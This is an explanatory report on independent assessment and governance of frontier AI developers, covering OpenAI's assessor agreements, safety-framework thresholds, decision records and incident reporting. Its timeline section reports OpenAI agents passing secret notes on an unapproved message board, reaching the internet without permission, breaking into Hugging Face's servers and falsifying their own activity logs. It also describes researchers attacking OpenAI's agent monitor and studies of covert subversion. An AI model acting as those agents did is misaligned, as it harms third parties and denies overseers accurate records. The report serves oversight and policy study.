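Even with all of this, an assessor still has to trust the company to some extent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels of assurance. It puts the best current practice at the lowest level and recommends that the leading developers aim soon for the next one, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the top level, and the paper considers the top two levels infeasible for now.

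Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Assessors could leak trade secrets or lose them to thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. One reason to embed assessors is that they take less information away when they work on the developer's premises and computers.

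### Six days at OpenAI

METR got several of these levels of access after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done. They were initially given two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the raw chains of thought, and arranged conversations with staff. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing, at its usual prices, for the analysis.

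This was enough to work out how about 700 agents came to join the attack and what most of them wanted from it. But the agreement with OpenAI limited the review to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all the data came from a single week, 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt lists what was out of scope: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into the systems they attacked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. The team also couldn't query the internal model responsible for most of the attack. (OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it any more either.)

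The team had so much to read in so little time that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Many of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack.

The review is therefore good evidence about what the agents did that week, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI could prevent another attack. Its limits came from OpenAI's control over time, data and scope, not from anyone paying METR to be lenient, so refusing a fee does not remove them. METR has since asked for much more in serious cases. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse their training data.

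METR and Redwood had deeper access in a second exercise that summer, when each sent a researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Between 21 July and 11 August, the two researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though OpenAI had somebody accompany them and kept their computers on site. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

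OpenAI could redact sensitive details from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose these redactions. In the Hugging Face review, by contrast, METR could tell readers that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. This difference matters because readers can discount a conclusion for missing evidence only if they know the evidence is missing.

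### Employee-level access, promised and delivered

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. METR usefully defined this standard in October, writing that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

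OpenAI's agreements with four assessors followed on 16 November. OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and thezvi points out that it didn't mention Altman's pledge. The four have quite different jobs:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; monitoring records; approved staff |
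| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Checkpoints, the model's recorded actions and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models; the tests and their results; approved researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

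Apollo will stay for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access. It would also cover how test results affect release decisions, which is one of the most useful things an assessor could examine. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

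Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. Testing them requires different kinds of access. Apollo can test the second by experimenting on models, but it needs training records for the first and records of internal use for the third.

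OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others.

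Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team turned off a monitor for a week to save computing power. Apollo might be able to establish this from the monitor's logs. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not that the monitor had been off.

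Apollo will publish two reports, which must list the questions it couldn't assess. It can also explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its findings. When Apollo and OpenAI disagree, OpenAI has a lot of control over which evidence appears, but Apollo can tell readers that the evidence is incomplete. These terms are clearly better than those of the summer's monitoring exercise. Transluce has less freedom because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

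Most critics compare these terms with Altman's pledge. thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the access provided falls far short of employee-level access. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read employees' Slack messages, and none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Von Arx adds that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves the members of some assessment teams and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the published terms support most of its complaint.

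In a statement to NPR, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to interview people outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

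Some of the restrictions are reasonable. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and a team of six can probably say more about four precise claims than about OpenAI as a whole. But confidentiality agreements and company-owned computers already partly address the worry about leaks. It is harder to see why an employee with a safety concern should need the company's approval to discuss it with a team already working inside the company. The critics are right that this isn't employee-level access, though later engagements could provide it if they are much broader.

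Anthropic made the pledge first, but it is hard to tell how far the company has kept it. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report this autumn. The 5 November review, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, alarmed many people in the field. These reviews are valuable, but they could have happened without the pledge, because METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and by March 2026 one of its staff had already spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. The reviews also don't by themselves show that anyone outside Anthropic has an employee's access.

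### Three dismissals

Assessors learn less from employees who are afraid to talk to them. In early October 2026, six weeks before it announced the embedded assessors, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face review, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took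 this to mean he was accused of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and to two other internal bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they followed the company's norms at the time, when OpenAI was still writing its policies for an unprecedented investigation. They deny leaking a story about new model designs to the press. Wang says OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she later opened a sensitive email there by accident and reported this within minutes.

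The letter asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise to outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It did not say what the breach was. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

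Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't fairly publish, but the researchers can't answer an accusation that nobody has spelled out. The public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders, not from the bodies the three had written to. If the Safety and Security Committee had investigated the dismissals itself and published its finding without the confidential details, its finding would be more credible than a statement by the managers involved.

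The dismissals could harm outside assessment even if OpenAI's account is true. Employees know that METR's main contact lost his job, apparently over how he talked to METR, but they don't know what he did wrong. Their safest response is to say as little as possible to assessors, even about things OpenAI would be happy to share. Clear written rules, which the letter requested, would protect OpenAI's secrets while letting employees know what they can safely discuss.

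### What happened when factories stopped paying their auditors

Assessors depend on developers for money as well as access. The best evidence on how financial dependence affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state's environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client.

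Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 factories at random into two groups of similar size. One group kept the old system, and in the other they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover an honest audit.
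- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their reports matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air). Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit, which suggests that they knowingly gave their clients the results they needed.

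Auditors in the reformed group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors. Factories in the reformed group also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The heaviest polluters accounted for most of the cut.

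Random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the central pool would have achieved alone.

### Which parts could work for AI?

The central pool is the easiest part to copy, because it doesn't depend on what the auditor measures. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their spending on training, and the fund could choose and pay the assessors. No single developer could then punish a critical assessor by cutting its fee. Someone other than the developers would need to run the fund, since the developers might all prefer lenient assessors.

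Random assignment requires several assessors who can do the same work. Several organisations could probably test whether a model refuses to help with a cyber-attack, so a fund could choose one at random. Few can study a model's internal workings as Goodfire does, so the fund might have to select the assessor for that work directly. This would still achieve most of the purpose of random assignment, which is to stop developers from choosing the assessor they expect to be most lenient.

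Repeat checks rely on two honest auditors getting roughly the same answer. In Gujarat, auditors could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI tests are similar, such as measuring how often a particular checkpoint produces dangerous instructions in response to a fixed set of requests. But there is no agreed unit or limit for assessing Apollo's claim that training did not reward subversion, and two competent teams could disagree about it in good faith. A second team could still check whether the first had overlooked important evidence.

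The accuracy bonus would be the most dangerous part to copy carelessly. If a fund paid assessors for agreeing with a second team, an assessor who found something everyone else missed could lose money. It would be better to pay a bonus only for work with a clear right answer.

Pollution fell partly because factories had reason to fear what the regulator might do with an honest report, a threat that was not part of the experiment. If nobody acts on assessments of AI models, making them more honest won't necessarily make the models safer.

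Pooled funding would also leave assessors dependent on developers for access. Gujarat's auditors largely avoided this problem because the state required the factories to have audits. METR says it already refuses payment for its risk assessments, so a developer can't pressure it by threatening to withhold a fee. But METR does accept access to models and free use of them, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and a developer that disliked a report could decline to invite it back. A pool could pay for computing, but access would be secure only if developers promised it for several years in a binding contract or the law required it.

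An assessor that hopes to sell products to developers, or to be bought by one for billions, has a reason to stay on good terms with them that no payment pool would remove. Apollo became a public benefit corporation in 2026 and offers a tool that monitors AI agents, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but was turned down. Neither case shows bias, and Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence.

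Licensing could help by giving assessors something to lose. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to audit them, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. It could withdraw accreditation from a careless or lenient auditor, who would then lose every client instead of just one. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. But licences alone may not be enough, because auditors in Gujarat already needed the regulator's approval under the old system and still filed false reports. The licensing body would have to repeat some of the auditors' work to find out which of them should keep their licences.

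The paper also recommends a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. This would be sensible in a large profession, but in this one, a rule that kept such people out of the field for years would leave very few people to do the assessments. Balesni helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI. METR began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

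### Small assessors and very large developers

Money is becoming less of a problem for the best-known assessor. In late 2025, METR (2025) estimated that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in the following year. By August 2026, it had secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. That is a lot for a research nonprofit, but Anthropic could have put about $81 million into a common pool with a tenth of one percent of the proceeds from its November share sale.

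Smaller assessors may need such a pool more, since Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the speed of development are straining evaluators. Free computing from a developer reduces their costs but makes them more dependent on that developer.

Finding enough skilled people would take longer than raising money. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI, where 394 employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development. Three people had six days to investigate an attack by hundreds of agents. A pool could pay for larger teams and longer visits, but it would have to compete for researchers with the companies being assessed.

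## Which measurements and reports make oversight effective?

An assessor with full access and secure funding still has to decide what to measure, and somebody with authority has to get the result in time to act on it. Three kinds of measure are useful:

- Capability measures show what a model can do, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks that it completes.
- Safeguard measures show how well the developer's protections work, such as how long skilled attackers need to trick the model into giving dangerous help.
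- Oversight measures show how people respond to what they learn: how many warnings staff raised, how many decisions changed as a result, and how long each response took.

Capability scores mean little on their own, because a weaker model without safeguards can be more dangerous than a very capable model with strong ones. Good results on both can still mislead if nobody acts on warnings. For example, a monitor may catch every agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) that leaves its test environment, but this prevents little harm if the person on duty lets the test continue.

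### Thresholds fixed in advance

Safety frameworks usually set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer must add safeguards before it releases a model.

Suppose a developer decides in January not to release any model that completes more than 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, unless outside testers have spent 200 hours trying and failing to get past the model's safeguards. In June, its new model completes 26 percent. The directors must now wait for the testers or explain why they are breaking their own rule. Without the rule, they would have to decide in June whether 26 percent is dangerous, with a launch date set and a rival's model already on sale. The evidence would be ambiguous, and they could easily find a respectable argument for going ahead.

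Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, compare such rules to the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. The exchange sets the threshold while everyone is calm, so nobody has to decide in a panic.

A threshold fixed in advance may be wrong, because the people who set it knew less than those who later apply it. A developer therefore needs a way to revise its thresholds, but it could also use revisions to avoid complying with them.

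### How a threshold weakens

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The next version referred only to "historical rates", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Without the specific example, people could more easily disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

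xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. In between, the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. This doesn't prove that xAI dropped them to accommodate Grok 4, but critics lost a clear standard to hold the company to.

Neither company justified these changes clearly. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic removed its promise to pause and explained why at length, which Stelling and colleagues treat as evidence that developers can revise their frameworks more openly. The explanation helps outsiders judge the change, but it doesn't constrain the company any more than a silent change would have. Requiring six months' notice or an outside body's consent would constrain it much more.

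A competitor's actions can weaken some thresholds without anyone rewriting them. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it would no longer apply once a rival released a model that enabled the same scenario. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework also let the company consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, although Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly.

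A developer can also stay below a threshold by choosing how to test the model. Suppose the model in the example completes 26 percent of the tasks with good tools and ten attempts at each, but only 14 percent with basic tools and one attempt. Both figures are accurate, but the developer can release the model immediately if it reports the lower one. Real attackers would use good tools and keep trying, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Yet five of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on whether their frameworks give reasons to believe that testers try as hard as real attackers would. None scored above 25 percent for letting third parties vet or contribute to its testing plans.

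Developers could largely prevent this by committing to the test when they set the threshold, including the tools and the number of attempts. Medical researchers do something similar when they register what will count as success before a trial begins. An outside assessor should probably keep the exact tasks secret, or a developer could train its model to do well on them. Even then, somebody has to judge whether the test still measures the danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that rules move discretion to the people who define, measure and verify the trigger, rather than eliminating it.

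### Grading what developers have written

In a study first published in December 2025 and later revised, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. Scores on each criterion could range from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

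Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI's at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere's framework scored lowest at 8 percent. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so a typical company could triple its score by copying its peers. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best answers combined would have scored 75 percent. Companies could adopt many governance practices from banks or airlines today, but good methods for quantifying the risk from a new model may not exist yet.

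OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 percent on having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic scored 25 percent, and the other nine companies scored 10 percent or less. Eight companies scored zero on having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and seven scored zero on internal audits. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

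The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which the study describes as aspirational. Three of its authors also helped write the risk management proposal that the criteria come from, and SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study discloses the work for G42 and gives reasons for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check them. Still, the gaps that nearly all the companies share are better evidence than the exact ranking. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers factors such as published research, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5.

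The study measures what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI's 90 percent reflects the promise that its Safety and Security Committee can demand information and that the board can reverse management's decisions. The score would be the same whether the committee had blocked five releases or none. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company with careful staff but a short framework would score badly, while a company could earn credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous.

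Anthropic's score also applies to the May 2025 version of its framework, in which Anthropic promised to send the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust a report on a model's safeguards before deploying the model. If this promise is still in the February 2026 version, the trustees have earlier warning of a release than their formal notice rights seem to give them.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which may make written commitments more binding. But the fines also give developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks that are harder to violate.

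### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

Since a well-written framework can exist without anyone following it, *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, proposes a test that requires some evidence of use. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to say publicly who inside the company can stop a decision, who outside checks it, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer needs four things:

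- The name of a person who owns the decision, not only of a committee or a job title.
- The date when the arrangement began or will begin.
- A number that somebody else can verify, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- A stop that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

OpenAI's safety committee would pass about half of this test. Its chair's name and the date it gained authority over releases are public, though the chair does not decide alone. The number and the tested stop are missing, but an admission that the committee has never stopped or tested anything would satisfy the last item.

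The committee could test its power to stop training by ordering a halt to a minor run without warning the team, while an outside observer recorded how long the team took to comply. This would show whether staff know whose orders to follow and whether the controls work, but not whether the committee would dare to halt the company's most valuable model.

The paper advises against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops could mean either an alert overseer or a careless developer. It recommends counting the decisions that changed after a challenge. This is a better measure, but managers could inflate it by proposing things they are happy to give up.

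Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to start a record of every consequential decision before they act. It would include who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor with its own funding and some authority to order a stop would read the whole record. A public summary would name the decision owner but not the people who objected, so that junior staff could object without damaging their careers.

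The main attraction of the proposal is that a developer could start publishing summaries next week without anyone's agreement. Until a supervisor exists, though, readers would have to trust the developer not to leave out an awkward decision. Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea, which they disclose. They also concede that the theories they draw on don't show that their measures would work.

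### When checking falls behind building

Under the same proposal, developers would publish how long each new generation of models takes to build, from the start of training until it is ready for release. They would also publish how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents were set out in advance. The concern is review debt, which builds up when a developer moves on to the next model before anyone has properly assessed the problems in the last one. A review time longer than the build time does not in itself make a model dangerous.

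The figures in this example are invented. A developer releases each model as soon as it is ready and immediately starts training the next. A review team can resolve five findings a month, such as unexplained test results or new ways to get around a safeguard.

| Model | New findings | Time to check them | Time to build the next model | Resolved by then | Still unresolved, including earlier ones |
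|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 6 months | 6 months | 30 | 0 |
| Second | 35 | 7 months | 4 months | 20 | 15 |
| Third | 40 | 8 months | 3 months | 15 | 40 |

When the fourth model is ready, the team still has 40 findings to clear, which would take eight months. The team kept checking at the same pace, but the developer built each model faster than the last, and each one raised more questions.

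One proposal is for the developer to announce beforehand what it must complete before taking the next step. If it had promised not to release a new model while more than ten findings remained unresolved, it would have had to hold back the third model for one month and the fourth for another five. If it had doubled the review team, the rule would not have delayed either model. The rule therefore rewards a developer for spending more on checking and doesn't always force it to slow down.

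Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game both time measurements as soon as the measurements have consequences. A developer could start the building clock late, or declare a review complete although the team had not understood the model. It could also define the review so narrowly that it left out the hardest questions. In the example, it could merge ten findings into one, or resolve the trivial ones first and leave a single serious one open. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the outside supervisor keep the clocks and the raw logs, check a sample of decisions and publish any change in the counting rules. Even accurate figures wouldn't show that a model is safe, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it was.

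### Early signs and late recognition

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long a developer can take to understand a warning it already has:

- On 7 May, during internal tests of an unreleased model, the events that led to the attack began, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
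- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents using the message board and decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
- On 9 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's servers.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI got in touch about it, still unaware that its own agents were responsible.
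- On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems. It connected the two a day later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

About eight weeks passed between the sightings in late May and OpenAI's discovery of what they had led to. The monitoring tool raised its alert twelve days before the agents reached Hugging Face, so halting the evaluation then might have prevented the break-in. The safeguard that failed on the day of the alert was the human response, which neither a capability test nor a test of the monitor would have measured.

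The staff who were on call should not be judged too harshly. Monitoring tools often raise false alarms, and OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The difficulty of assessing alarms as they arrive is a good reason to write the rule beforehand. If OpenAI had required staff to suspend any evaluation in which agents reached the internet without permission, nobody would have had to decide how serious the breach was. Such a rule would sometimes interrupt harmless tests, but a short interruption is much less disruptive than a delayed release.

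A list of open warnings might also have helped, if each warning had a date, an owner and a deadline for telling someone senior. When the June alert arrived, the list would have shown the May sightings still open after a month, and the two together would have been harder to dismiss. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that companies should record the time between a serious warning sign and an adequate assessment of it, though they rightly don't derive a general standard from this one case.

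### Internal, confidential and public reports

Internal reports are the fastest to deliver and can include everything. But the people who receive them may want the project to continue, and can ignore the reports without anyone outside noticing.

A confidential report to an outside body, such as a regulator, can also contain details that would help attackers or rivals. The outside body doesn't profit from the project, but the public cannot tell whether it acts on the report.

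Public reports let customers, journalists and other developers react, but they tend to come late, and the company has a lot of influence over what they cover. OpenAI published its technical report on the attack on 26 August, more than five weeks after it understood what had happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had limited METR and Redwood's review to a single week in July, so the public relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of the signs it missed in May and June. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing these signs, since they make it look worse.

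*Who Can Say No?* proposes a decision record that would combine confidential and public reporting. A developer could keep an entry's content secret for a stated reason and period, but would have to disclose that the entry exists. The public could have learned from an entry for 27 June that staff received a warning and let an evaluation continue, without learning how the agents got out.

### Protection for people who report

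All these reports depend on someone being willing to write the first one. The American aviation industry learned this after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

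The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national scheme for reporting near misses. But pilots had little reason to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to the space agency NASA, which can't punish them and removes names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

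AI developers could benefit from something similar. Anthropic searched its own test records for break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. If OpenAI had been able to share confidentially what it saw in May, Anthropic might have started searching two months sooner.

Companies' written protections for staff who report problems vary widely. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90 percent on this criterion because its framework lets employees report violations anonymously, promises them protection from retaliation, and sends complaints about the responsible executive to the board. G42 also scored 90 percent, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75. OpenAI scored 25 percent because it mentions a whistleblower policy but its framework doesn't promise not to retaliate. That score predates its dismissal of the three safety researchers in October 2026. Whatever the truth of that case, an employee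 who notices something odd would be safer reporting it to a body that, like NASA, has no stake in the company.

Removing names from reports would protect AI researchers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots might have flown a given approach, but perhaps only ten people know about a given training run, and their managers could guess which of them had reported it. A ban on retaliation and an outside body that can investigate claims of it therefore matter more at an AI developer. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety by itself, because it can fall when fewer things go wrong or when more people are afraid to report problems.

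The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) also looks to aviation's incident reporting, but warns that such practices may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor. Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, but AI researchers may see nothing unusual if agents hide what they are doing. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a separate system, never the agent itself, to record what an agent does.

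## Can developers hold one another to a standard?

Rival developers know what a careful safety test looks like, and they can lose a lot from one another's accidents. A coordinating body tries to use that knowledge and shared interest for oversight. Two older industries tried this, with quite different results.

### Why rivals might police one another, and why they might not

An accident at one company can hurt the others, because customers and politicians often blame the whole industry. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their agents, but the White House Accord that followed calls for the same safeguards at Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as well.

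A shared rule can also remove the penalty for going first. Suppose two developers have each finished a model that would earn $10 billion. Testing it properly costs $1 billion. A company that skips the tests while its rival does them reaches the market first and takes $4 billion of the rival's profit. Each untested model also costs both companies $2 billion on average, since an accident would bring lost customers and stricter laws for everyone. (All these figures are invented.)

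| | Company A earns | Company B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| A skips the tests, B does them | $12 billion | $3 billion |
| Both skip the tests | $6 billion | $6 billion |

Both companies are better off if both test, but each earns $3 billion more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. So neither the shared risk nor a promise without inspections or penalties is enough to keep them careful. A penalty of more than $3 billion would be enough if inspectors caught every skipped test. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed $6 billion.

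If customers trust all members of a safety group equally, a careless company gains the most by joining and has little reason to improve afterwards. The careful members may also hesitate to expel it, because the public would then learn that the group had let in a dangerous company.

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products looks a lot like one to restrict supply. Safety is a weak defense in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

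Agreements on technical standards carry less antitrust risk, provided that companies don't use them to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of an American fire safety association with about 230 new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The largest of these makers later lost an antitrust case over the vote in the Supreme Court. AI developers can therefore probably agree on how to test a model for hacking skills, but an agreement on when to release it would be much riskier.

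### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The operators there had made the same mistake, but nobody had passed on a clear warning.

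The accident also hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paused new operating licences, and federal law requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the responsible operator's insurance covers. Joseph Rees called his study of the industry's response *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. INPO collects reports of near misses and sends the lessons to all the plants. It also inspects each plant roughly every two years. A team that includes staff from other utilities spends about two weeks watching people work, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

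INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but the chief executives discuss them at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant was rated poorly must face peers whose plants he has put at risk. Rees regards this peer pressure as one of INPO's main sources of influence.

A bad rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets prices.

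Unlike the NRC, INPO can't close a plant, and Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests how much this matters. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done too little in response. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's pressure worked only after the shutdown, when INPO told the company's directors that senior management was to blame. The chief executive and the president both left in 1988.

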